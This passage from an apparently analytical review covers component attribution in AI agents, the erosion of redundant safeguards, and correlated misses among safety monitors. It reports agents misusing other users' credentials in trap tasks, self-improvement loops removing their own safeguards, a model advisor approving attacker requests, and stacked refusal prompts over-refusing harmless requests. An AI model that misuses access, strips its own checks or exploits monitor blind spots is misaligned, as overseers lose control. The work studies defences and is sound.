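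Banks have the same difficulty when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual procedure, in which an analyst replaces last year's inputs with this year's one at a time, much like stacking components. How much of the difference the analyst assigns to each input can vary considerably with the order of replacement. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, warn that this kind of procedure risks being arbitrary.

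Both papers turn to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. It is a component's average contribution over all the orders in which the stack could be assembled. For component i among n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. There are n! orders in total, and in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them the components in S come before i and the rest come after. With five components, each size of S, from zero to four, gets one fifth of the weight. The average effect in a factorial design instead weights every stack equally, so medium-sized stacks get the most weight in total because there are more of them.

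Budhathoki and colleagues list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

- The credits add up to the total.
- Two components that always contribute the same amount get the same credit.
- A component that never changes the score gets none.
- If an experimenter adds two scores together, the credits for the combined score are the sums of the credits for each.

These properties are attractive, but they assume that every order is possible. In the robot, P and H have to come after E. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, describe a version that Faigle and Kern proposed in 1992, which averages only over the feasible orders. The robot has two, so the credits for success are

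- E: (0 + 0) / 2 = 0
- P: (−6 + 11) / 2 = +2.5
- H: (−3 − 20) / 2 = −11.5

Using all six orders requires supplying scores for P alone, H alone, and P with H. One natural assumption is that P and H do nothing without E, so all three stacks succeed in 80 episodes, like the bare robot. The credits then become −7.3 for E, +2.7 for P and −4.3 for H. Adding E to the bare robot changes nothing, but E now gets most of the negative credit because in some orders it comes last and activates the other two. H looks much less harmful for the same reason.

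The credits depend heavily on this assumption. If the code's default value for a missing risk estimate makes H park the robot, success with H but without E is 0. P's credit stays at +2.7, but E's becomes +32.7 and H's becomes −44.3. A default value that no working robot would use therefore makes E look like the most helpful component instead of the most harmful.

Mei and Lin recommend combining or grouping inputs that can't run separately, and choosing the groups before looking at the results. A grouped calculation goes through all the members of one group before starting the next. If P and H still do nothing without E, putting P and H in one group and E in its own changes the credits again.

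| Orders averaged (invented robot, success) | E | P | H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two feasible orders | 0 | +2.5 | −11.5 | −9 |
| All six, with P and H inert without E | −7.3 | +2.7 | −4.3 | −9 |
| All six, with the robot parked if H lacks E | +32.7 | +2.7 | −44.3 | −9 |
| P and H grouped, both inert without E | −4.5 | +1.3 | −5.8 | −9 |

All four rows describe the same working robot. They differ only in how they divide the interactions and in their assumptions about stacks that can't run, so another deployment test couldn't establish which row is right. In this sense, credit is a convention. The five measured scores and the differences between them are facts about the robot.

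The two feasible orders aren't a neutral choice either, since they count equally only if the experimenter decides that they should. Lee and colleagues also allow weights that make one component more likely to come late. Let q be the weight on the order E, P, H, so that the order E, H, P has weight 1 − q. Then the credits are

P: 11 − 17q

H: −20 + 17q

The weights determine how the interaction of 17 is split between P and H. Equal weights give P a credit of +2.5 and H a credit of −11.5, as before. If q is 0.75, P's credit is −1.75 and H's is −7.25, so P changes from a component that helps to one that harms. Lee and colleagues suggest varying the weights to find credits that are this unstable.

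Two rules can divide the credit differently even if they treat the same subsets as feasible. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) considers a three-player game in which player 1 together with either of the others is worth 1, and player 2 may not go first. Averaging over the four feasible orders gives players 1, 2 and 3 credits of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The paper's own rule, derived from the network of allowed steps, gives different credits for the same restricted game.

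### When an average credit misleads

Despite these problems, researchers have begun to use Shapley values for agents built on language models. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply them to four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on mistakes. They replace a module with a version that runs on a small default model, Llama 3 8B, rather than removing it, so all 16 combinations can run. A module's Shapley value then measures only the benefit of upgrading it from the default model. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values from all 32 combinations of five components.

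To test whether the credits are predictive, *SkillShapley* (2026) ranks the steps in an agent's written instructions by Shapley value, removes the highest-ranked steps, and measures how quickly performance falls. On all three tasks, performance fell faster than with a ranking based on leave-one-out effects. This would be expected when steps overlap, because leave-one-out effects miss steps that duplicate each other. The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley value, because calculating it exactly already uses the scores of the shortened instructions that are then tested.

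So the credits can help a developer decide which components to examine first. They are much less suitable for deciding what to remove because, like the average effects from a factorial design, they can differ greatly from a component's effect in any particular configuration. In the invented robot, for example, H's credit is −11.5, but its actual effects are −3 and −20.

P makes the robot both more useful and safer only if the robot has H. Without H, adding P reduces violations by 25 but also reduces successes by 6. A developer could not tell this from P's credits, which are averages over the two feasible orders: +2.5 for success and −13.5 for violations.

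An average can also lead to the wrong decision about the full stack. Suppose the developers score the invented robot by its successes minus half its violations:

- E alone: 80 − 20 = 60
- E and P: 74 − 7.5 = 66.5
- E and H: 60 − 4 = 56
- E, P and H: 71 − 3 = 68

H lowers this score by 4 when it is added before P and raises it by 1.5 when it is added after, so its credit averages −1.25. Developers who removed every component with negative credit would remove H, and the robot's score would drop from 68, the best of the four combinations, to 66.5.

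## Can a safeguard matter if removing it changes nothing?

A safeguard can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because another safeguard may prevent the same harm. If either of two checks is enough to stop an agent from deleting the wrong file, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero because the other is still there. A developer who concludes that neither is needed and removes both will lose files when the agent tries to delete the wrong one.

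A removal is masked when it causes no new harm because another safeguard still prevents that harm. When several safeguards overlap, every individual removal can be masked, even if the safeguards together prevent a lot of harm. The leave-one-out effects, measured by removing one safeguard at a time, then add up to far less than the effect of removing them all.

So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, measure how much protection an agent has left. They call an agent protected if it does harm in at most 5% of runs on tasks that tempt it to. Its margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal takes it above that threshold:

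m(T) = the smallest |T \ T′| over all subsets T′ of T with h(T′) > 0.05

Here T is the set of safeguards that are on, h is the harm rate, and |T \ T′| is the number of safeguards removed to get from T to T′. With a margin of 1, removing one particular safeguard exposes the agent. With a margin of 2, the agent stays protected if any one safeguard is removed, but removing a particular pair exposes it.

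### Harm with every combination of four safeguards

So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of four written safeguards in two simulated environments. In one of them, AppWorld, an agent carries out requests in everyday apps, using notes that contain login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the relevant app holds another user's working login, which the task never requires. A program checks the records and counts harm if the agent does anything in the other user's account beyond logging in.

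The four safeguards are pieces of text given to the model:

- AUTH puts the owner's name on every note.
- VERIFY tells the agent to use a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- PROFILE tells the agent to check, after logging in, that the account belongs to the requester.
- CAUTION tells the agent to use only the requester's logins.

The table gives harm rates for some of the combinations, using the study's main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The DeepSeek rates come from 60 trap tasks and the Qwen rates from 30.

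| Safeguards on | Harm with DeepSeek | Harm with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| All except AUTH | 0.008 | 0.367 |
| AUTH only | 0 | 0.133 |
| VERIFY only | 0.008 | 0.600 |
| PROFILE and CAUTION | 0.058 | 0.333 |
| CAUTION only | 0.167 | 0.467 |
| PROFILE only | 0.417 | 0.400 |
| None | 0.692 | 0.600 |

Removing any one of VERIFY, PROFILE and CAUTION from the full stack left harm at zero with both models. With DeepSeek, removing only AUTH raised harm to 0.008, while removing all four safeguards raised it to 0.692.

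The margin with DeepSeek is 2, because removing AUTH and VERIFY together leaves harm at 0.058, just over the threshold. Harm is that high partly because the scoring counts the account check that PROFILE requires as use of another user's account. If that check is not counted, the margin is 3. With Qwen3-30B the margin is 1, because that model relies heavily on AUTH. The same four pieces of text therefore give different amounts of protection with different models. *SafeRedirect* (2026) reports a similar result for another set of written rules, one of which made no measurable difference on one model and was essential on another.

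A model's own habits can also hide the effect of removing a safeguard. In a customer-service benchmark, So and colleagues deleted the instruction to get confirmation before changing a record, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. An ablation with that model can't show what the instruction would do for a model that doesn't already ask.

To find out how visible a masked removal is, they ran the agent before and after each removal on the same trap tasks and counted the tasks in which only the later version did harm. This new harm averaged 0.016 for removals that left the agent protected and 0.422 for those that did not. They sorted the removals using one set of tasks and measured the harm on another, so the sorting alone doesn't explain the gap. A check on four trap tasks would notice new harm of 0.016 with probability

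1 − (1 − 0.016)⁴ ≈ 0.06

and new harm of 0.008 would take about 200 tasks to notice four times out of five.

### Agents that remove their own safeguards

Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts and rules. An acceptance rule keeps the new version if it scores better than the old one on a batch of tasks. This amounts to an ablation study whose results are applied automatically, so the agent can accumulate removals whose effects are masked.

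So and colleagues ran 411 of these improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 loops, the proposed change in each round was to remove one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. Most loops had eight rounds and batches of 40 tasks, about four of them traps.

With DeepSeek in AppWorld, removing a safeguard barely changed how many tasks the agent solved. One rule, which kept any version that solved more tasks, accepted 63% of the masked removals. It would also have accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing, so luck explains much of the 63%. Five of the six loops using this rule ended above the harm threshold, four of them with no safeguards left. A stricter rule, which required a statistically significant gain, accepted 2 of 42 masked removals, and none of its six loops ended unprotected.

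Another rule rejected any version that did new harm on the batch's trap tasks. Under it, one loop removed PROFILE, AUTH and CAUTION in turn, leaving only VERIFY, and no new harm appeared in any of the three batches. With DeepSeek, the final version misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, well below the threshold. With Qwen3-30B, the same text led to misuse in 57.5% of runs, compared with none for the original four safeguards.

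With Qwen3-30B, final versions that kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs, AUTH alone in 9 of 40, and versions without AUTH in 89 of 200. The model often ran out of steps in all of these groups, which counts against the explanation that it simply tries any login once it runs out of ideas. But Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would deploy it, and two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5% of runs with only VERIFY. The experiment shows that changing the model can expose the loss of a backup safeguard, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

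### Why a larger test can remove more safeguards

A significance test works well for safeguards that don't reduce task success, because removing them produces no real gain to detect. But some safeguards do reduce it, such as CONFIRM in the second environment, OpsSim. There, an agent clears old entries from a simulated operations service and must not delete any that are still in use. CONFIRM tells the agent to ask the owner first, which takes a step and fails if the owner doesn't answer. Removing CONFIRM therefore produces a real gain in task success, which a larger batch makes easier to detect.

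Suppose that removing a safeguard lets the agent solve k tasks it previously failed and causes no new failures. If the agent were equally good with and without the safeguard, the probability that all k changes would be improvements is (1/2)ᵏ, which is below 5% once k reaches 5. Five tasks are 25% of a batch of 20, 12.5% of a batch of 40 and about 4% of a batch of 120. If a safeguard turns 8% of successes into failures, the two smaller tests will therefore usually miss the harm, while the largest will usually detect it.

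So and colleagues checked this by keeping the owner silent on a fixed share of tasks, which determined how large a drawback CONFIRM had. The table shows how many of the six loops that used the significance rule ended above the harm threshold.

| Success lost to CONFIRM | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | not run | 0 | 5 |
| 0.08 | not run | 1 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 6 | not run |

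The batches of 120 contained repeats because the pool had only 60 tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 removals accepted with those batches. The comparison between batches of 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact cost at which protection fails. A larger batch measures task success more accurately, but that doesn't help when the rule doesn't account for the safeguard's purpose.

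### Testing every further removal

One remedy is the margin-aware rule from So and colleagues, which accepts a change only if the new version of the agent stays protected when any one of its safeguards is removed. The rule tests each removal on 30 trap tasks. In AppWorld, all six loops under this rule stayed protected.

A thorough harm check of the new version itself, using a similar number of runs, also kept all six loops protected, but the margin-aware rule kept more safeguards in every matched pair of loops. With Qwen3-30B, the final versions under the margin-aware rule misused credentials in 4% of runs, compared with 21% under the harm check.

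The margin-aware rule needed 1,228 extra runs over six loops. It can also produce agents that complete fewer tasks. In a version of OpsSim with only three steps per task, the rule kept three of the four safeguards, and the final agents solved 65% of ordinary tasks. Agents from loops with the simple rule solved all of them, though most were no longer protected.

Thirty tasks are also too few for a reliable check. An agent with a true harm rate of 10% passes about 18% of the time, and four of the six AppWorld loops ended with a margin of 1 instead of the 2 that an exact check would have preserved. The significance rule averaged a margin of 1.83 on those loops, against 1.33 for the thirty-task check, without any extra runs. But it did so by rejecting nearly every edit, including, in 92% of trials, one that really improved task success by 7.5 percentage points.

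Testing removals protects only the safeguards on the list, and only against being removed whole. When a language model rewrote the text freely, the margin-aware rule let it weaken VERIFY in all three loops. When So and colleagues ran an existing prompt optimizer, GEPA, three times, its final versions kept every credential rule word for word, but two of them had changes elsewhere. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of those two versions and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original.

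### The predictions that failed

So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. For three of the others, the results went in the predicted direction but fell short. Two more underestimated the effect, and two overestimated how well a rule that checks for harm would work.

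One of those last two concerned a version of OpsSim without overlap, in which each trap has exactly one safeguard against it. There, So and colleagues expected the rule that rejects new harm to keep all six loops protected, but five lost protection because the traps that a removal exposed were too rare to turn up in a small batch. A safeguard can therefore look useless even when no other safeguard duplicates it, if the hazard it guards against is rare. A larger check, with 120 runs on trap tasks, caught every harmful removal in this version.

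The explanation of the AppWorld results also came partly after the fact. The original prediction was that removing safeguards would bring real gains in success. The explanation that chance was driving the removals came only after that prediction failed to replicate on a fresh sample. The later predictions about batch size are stronger evidence, because their numbers were fixed in advance and all seven held.

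### Do two safeguards miss the same cases?

Margin depends on whether one safeguard catches what another misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures this directly for safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions, using 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. The safeguards are one rule layer, which compares each action with 174 text patterns, and four language models that act as judges.

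The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss

0.134 × 0.105 ≈ 1.4%

The two together missed 7 actions, or 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would together miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. The second judge therefore stopped only about half of what the first let through.

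Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of the dangerous actions, all of them miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P and taking logarithms gives

n = ln P / ln g

For layers with different miss rates, g is their geometric mean, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). For the rule layer and the judge, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so

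n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.06

For the two judges, g ≈ 0.1054 and

n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32

The rule layer and the judge count as about two independent layers, and the two judges as about one and a third. Two layers with equal miss rates that always missed the same actions would count as exactly one. If the miss rates differ, the minimum is higher (1.06 for the rule layer and this judge), so Yang reports the minimum next to each result.

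There were only seven joint misses, and the 95% interval for the rule layer and judge runs from 1.72 to 2.48. Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer's misses and any judge's, but a formal test did not establish independence. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of the rule layer and a paired judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

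Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A judge from another company scored between 1.26 and 1.43 when paired with each of the others. One likely reason is that some actions are hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. This difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measures it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study of safeguards around chat models, attributes 71% of the association between most pairs of safeguards to how easily the unprotected model produces each harmful answer.

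Yang's figures are for fixed lists of actions. No adversary adapted to the safeguards, so a score near 2 doesn't show how well they would protect against one who did.

### Accuracy alone does not predict what a layer adds

A layer contributes to a stack by catching what the rest of the stack misses. To measure that contribution, Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges, listed the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many an extra layer would catch. Summed over the four stacks, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Their accuracy gives no hint of this, since the rule layer alone missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and the judges averaged 13.3%. (These figures use a stricter definition of a miss than the earlier 13.4%.)

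Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate to 11.1%, but it still caught the same 86. The judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules stopped, and none of it had got past three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, added 9.

Independent errors aren't enough either if a layer misses too much. The rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which the default rules weren't written for. Even if its errors are independent of its partner's, such a layer lets through about half of what its partner misses.

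The scoring of escalations affects these results as well. Any layer could answer "review", meaning that a human should decide. One judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of them if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed:

- The judge is either by far the most accurate or about average.
- Its misses are either less correlated with the other judges' than usual or about as correlated.
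- Stacks with the rule layer significantly beat stacks of judges in either 6 or 12 of 12 comparisons.
- Adding this judge to the other three catches either 21 more actions or 13.
- Pairing it with a judge from another company seems to give a clear advantage, or about half as much.

Some of these are changes in size rather than reversals, but in all five, counting "review" as a catch made the judge that deferred most often look better. That scoring is right only if a human reads the escalations and decides well. Yang had no data on whether that happens, so reports the results both ways.

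### When overlap costs too much

Each redundant safeguard can also stop legitimate work, so it isn't sensible to keep every one. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard and 45.2% with one guard that checked its plans. The drop was mostly due to false alarms.

False alarms accumulate when safeguards are stacked. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older, small chat model and tested 100 harmless requests. Between them, the safeguards led to refusals of 60 of these requests when tested separately, but the full stack refused 83. One safeguard, a prompt that encourages refusal, raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 39%, but only reduced the share of 800 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 73.5% to 71.3%. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested let through fewer harmful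 answers than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

Adding safeguards doesn't always make an agent much worse at ordinary tasks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) stacked four defences against planted information in an agent's memory and found no detectable loss of accuracy on ordinary conversations, with margins of error from ±2.4 to ±4.6 percentage points. The stack used 4.5% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Two of the defences never intervened, but that is no reason to remove them, because the conversations contained no attacks and this dataset could not have triggered one of the two.

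There is a good case for removing safeguards in the three-step version of OpsSim. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. When So and colleagues protected only CONFIRM from removal, the final agents solved 95% and did no harm in the final tests. However, these agents depend almost entirely on CONFIRM. The experimenters also had to know in advance which safeguard to keep, which they had learned by measuring all 16 combinations.

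### Evidence that would justify a removal

Before removing a safeguard, a developer needs evidence that keeping it does some harm. Tests with and without the safeguard have to use the same model. In an earlier version of his study, Bhowmik blamed one defence for a 4.4-point loss of accuracy, but an accidental change of model caused 2.9 points of it. If two safeguards do the same job, the developer can also use the harm each does to decide which one to keep. *Ajar* (2026) compares defences that limit an agent's permissions and finds two that leave almost the same amount of unneeded access open, although the share of ordinary tasks lost is 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other.

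The developer then has to test the agent without the safeguard, and again with each of the other safeguards also removed, one at a time. If there are four safeguards, testing one candidate for removal takes four versions of the agent. If all four versions stay below the harm threshold, the agent will still have a margin of at least 2 after the candidate is removed.

With DeepSeek in AppWorld, PROFILE passes this test. Harm is zero without it, and at most 0.025 when any one other safeguard is also missing. AUTH narrowly fails, because removing it together with VERIFY raises harm to 0.058. The case for removing PROFILE is still weak. The full stack lowered task success on two sets of tasks but not on a third, and no result isolates how much PROFILE contributed to the drop.

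The test needs enough tasks that contain the hazard. If an agent does no harm in 30 independent trap tasks, its true harm rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). To bring that limit below 5%, the agent would have to complete 59 such tasks without doing any harm.

If the developer might switch to another model, the tests have to include that model too. With Qwen3-30B, removing AUTH alone takes the agent above the threshold, with or without PROFILE, so removing PROFILE couldn't leave a margin of 2. After each removal, the developer has to retest the remaining safeguards, because any of them may now be the only one preventing some harm.

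## When does adding a component make an agent worse?

If an agent's score falls after a developer adds a component, the cause could be any of these:

- The component harms in every stack, so the developer should drop or redesign it.
- It harms only beside certain other components, so the developer can keep it and change the combination.
- It harms only with a certain model or on a certain task, so it may belong in one product and not in another.

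The first two both occur in the invented robot. Its shield H lowers task success with or without the penalty P, while P lowers task success only when H is absent.

A score can also fall because components are connected incorrectly. When Bhowmik first stacked his four memory defences, he wrapped them around one another, which cut one off from the memory store and made it fail on every question. The error caused a crash, so he found and fixed it before the reported runs. Without the crash, it could easily have been mistaken for a real conflict between defences.

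### Five components in every combination

*More Is Not Always Better*, a study by Ming Liu, tests whether agents get worse as developers add components. The components are general agent parts, not safety parts, but the same questions arise for safeguards. Each one is a block of text in the prompt:

- Tool use gives the model commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Planning tells it to plan how to gather information before each action.
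- Memory tells it to keep track of what it has found.
- Structured reasoning sets a format for each step of its reasoning.
- Reflection tells it to check after each step whether it is getting closer.

Liu ran all 32 subsets on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small one with 8 billion parameters, and the score measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. He then repeated 16 of the subsets with ten seeds. (The experiments involve no training, so a seed here fixes only the random choices in an evaluation.) These are the eleven he lists:

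| Components on | First seed | Mean of ten seeds | p, against tool use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use alone | 0.284 | 0.233 | |
| with memory | 0.180 | 0.227 | 0.679 |
| with planning | 0.204 | 0.222 | 0.365 |
| with reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.450 |
| with reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.364 |
| with memory and reflection | 0.204 | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| with reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.008 |
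| with planning, memory and reasoning | 0.210 | 0.181 | 0.016 |
| with planning and reasoning | 0.147 | 0.181 | 0.001 |
| with all four (the full stack) | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.023 |
| with planning, reasoning and reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.001 |

Tool use alone beat the full stack by 0.233 to 0.177 and did better in eight of the ten seeds. It ranked first on the first seed, so including that seed might have biased the comparison in its favor, but the difference remains significant without it (p = 0.046).

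Every addition lowered the average, but four of the ten drops could easily be due to chance. Liu corrects for six comparisons, although the table has ten. With the same correction applied to all ten, only the two results with p = 0.001 remain significant, and both are for stacks that add planning and structured reasoning together. So there is decent evidence that some larger stacks are worse than tool use alone, but little evidence that adding memory, planning or structured reasoning on its own does harm.

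### How much of the harm is interference?

Liu defines cross-component interference as any case in which adding a component lowers the score. This definition is broader than the name suggests, because it includes a component that lowers every stack's score by 5 points without interacting with any other component.

Liu fitted a model in which each component raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever other components are on. It explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores on the first seed. Adding interactions between pairs of components made the model worse at predicting left-out stacks. He concludes that the harm is mainly additive and that developers can assess each component independently.

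However, most of the 91.6% comes from tool use, which alone explains 86.1% of the variation. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the rest. Stacks with tool use averaged 0.204 and stacks without it averaged 0.043, partly because the tool instructions include the command for submitting an answer.

A more direct check is to compare the additive model's prediction for the full stack with the measured result. The model predicts a drop of 0.034 from adding the other four components to tool use. The actual drop was 0.074 on the first seed, and 0.056 over ten seeds with a standard error of about 0.02. Additive effects therefore account for roughly half of the drop on the first seed, and the prediction is close enough to the ten-seed figure that interactions may not be needed to explain it.

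Planning came closest to harming every stack it was added to. It lowered the score in 15 of 16 stacks on the first seed, in all three comparisons available from the ten-seed table, and in 12 of 16 stacks with a larger model. But the agents had only four steps per question, so a plan had little time to help. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested longer tasks and found that adding planning alone to a simple software-writing agent improved the scores of both models, though by different amounts.

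Reflection looks more like a component that does harm only in some combinations. Over ten seeds, adding it to tool use alone lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193, but adding it to tool use with structured reasoning barely changed the score (0.215 to 0.220). The difference between these two effects, the interaction, is +0.045, about twice its standard error if the four averages vary independently. On the first seed alone, the interaction was +0.126.

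### A ranking that changed with the seed

Results from a single seed can be very misleading. The stack with planning, tool use, structured reasoning and reflection ranked third of 32 on the first seed, at 0.254, but last of the eleven listed over ten seeds, at 0.170.

Some of the study's more striking claims rely on that first score. Liu reports that components often change from harmful to helpful as more are added. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also on. That gain is the difference between 0.160 and 0.254, so if 0.254 was mostly luck, most of the gain was too.

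Adding reflection to planning, tool use and structured reasoning also appeared to help on the first seed, where the score rose from 0.147 to 0.254. Over all ten seeds in the table, adding it lowered the score slightly, from 0.181 to 0.170.

Liu also counts how often a component contributed more to a larger stack than to a smaller one contained in it. This happened in 183 of 325 comparisons (56.3%), which he treats as a warning against adding components one at a time. But purely additive effects with noisy scores would produce this result about half the time, and his interval for the rate (43% to 66%) includes 50%.

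### Picking the best subset after the fact

Liu tested six combinations of model and benchmark, and in each one the best smaller subset of components matched or beat the full stack. This is weak evidence against full stacks, because chance would produce a similar result. Five components give 31 smaller subsets and only one full stack. Even among only the 16 stacks with tool use, if all were equally good, a smaller one would score highest 15 times in 16.

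Chance can also inflate the winning margin. The ten-seed table shows a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the scores of 15 equally good stacks vary independently by that much, the best will on average score 0.07 above their true mean. With Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, the best subset on HotpotQA beat the full stack by 0.069 (0.441 to 0.372), but that comparison used one seed and wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

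The solution is to pick the best subset on some seeds and tasks, then compare it with the full stack on others. Dropping the first seed from the main comparison does roughly this, and tool use alone still wins. The other settings have only one seed each, so they don't allow the same check. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the best subset scored 0.43 and the full stack scored 0.24. That gap is large enough that I expect some of it to remain in a new test, but probably not all.

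Those GSM8K scores also don't support the warning about adding components one at a time. Liu writes that this procedure would have stopped at tool use alone, which scored 0.22. But in his table, adding reflection raises the score to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best result.

### When a larger model reverses the effect

With the 8-billion-parameter model on the first seed, all 15 stacks that combined tool use with other components scored below tool use alone. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 scored above it. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the smaller model's score by 0.072 and raised the larger model's by the same amount.

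The 15 comparisons suggest that the harm depends on the model, but they are not fully independent because they all share one baseline, the score for tool use alone. A lucky or unlucky baseline shifts all of them in the same direction. The smaller model's baseline was lucky, since its first-seed score of 0.284 was 0.051 above its ten-seed average. The larger model had only one seed, so we can't tell whether its baseline of 0.369 was unlucky.

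Liu suggests that stronger models tolerate more components. Claude Haiku 4.5's results fit this, since its scores were nearly the same with one component as with five. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) notes two conflicting published predictions, one that the strongest models gain most from added components and one that the gains shrink as models improve. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of 66 configurations in which the ranking of frontier models reversed when the software around them changed.

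### The same guardrails around two models

The safety example comes from *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, five language-model agents run the control room of a nuclear power plant while an attacker sends them messages. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, such as core cooling. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

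The researchers tested a stack of ten guardrails, including a check on who may order which action and a rule that two agents must agree on important actions. They ran it in normal operation and during a coolant leak, and with and without a safety advisor, one of the five agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Each figure is based on about 72 sessions.

| Situation | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
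|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, with advisor | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation, no advisor | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, with advisor | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, no advisor | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

In normal operation with the advisor, the guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues give no intervals, but their counts imply 95% intervals of roughly −27 to −7 points for GPT-5.4-mini and −6 to +25 points for Claude. It is therefore fairly certain that the guardrails helped GPT-5.4-mini, but the increase for Claude could be due to chance. The true intervals are probably wider because the sessions came in 36 related pairs.

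Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the operator model, not the configuration. Their table doesn't quite support this, because the direction also changes within each model. The guardrails raised attack success for GPT-5.4-mini during a leak with no advisor, and lowered it for Claude in normal operation with no advisor.

They suggest that the guardrails act only on structured output, such as a formal action request or a cited procedure, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often expressed harmful steps in ordinary prose, which the guardrails couldn't classify. This would explain why the guardrails failed to help Claude, but not why they would make things worse.

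The advisor may better explain the rise. All five agents ran on the same model, so changing the operator model also changed the advisor. In normal operation with the guardrails on, adding the advisor lowered attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude. In the logs, the Claude advisor approved many requests that the GPT advisor vetoed. A safeguard that runs on a language model can therefore behave differently when the model changes, even if its instructions stay the same.

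Each operator model also faced its own set of attacks, so differences between the models partly reflect differences between the attacks. Attacks succeeded more often against Claude than against GPT-5.4-mini across the whole table (37.5% vs. 23.7%), but slightly less often on a fixed set of 149 recorded sessions (8.7% vs. 11.4%). The fixed set has no sessions from normal operation with the advisor and guardrails on, so it can't confirm the most dramatic result. Lee and colleagues caution that this result needs repeated seeds.

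Adding a defence that changes the model itself can also make an earlier defence less effective. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) reports that in one Llama model, the risk that the first defence targeted rose from 0.467 to 0.510 after a second defence, aimed at a different risk, was added. In another Llama model, the same pair of defences lowered it from 0.529 to 0.409.

### Too many things to learn in 208 episodes

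Some components have to learn from experience before they can help, so they may do harm because the agent hasn't run for long enough. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers this explanation for an agent that divides money among ten stocks. The agent remembers earlier episodes, learns which way of consulting its memory works best, and periodically reflects on its mistakes. It has 208 episodes, and the last 28 are the test.

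The score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the variability of returns, scaled to a year. Memory and reflection raised it from 1.35 to 2.13, averaged over five seeds, though this gain isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). Each of four further additions then lowered it:

| Added to the agent | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
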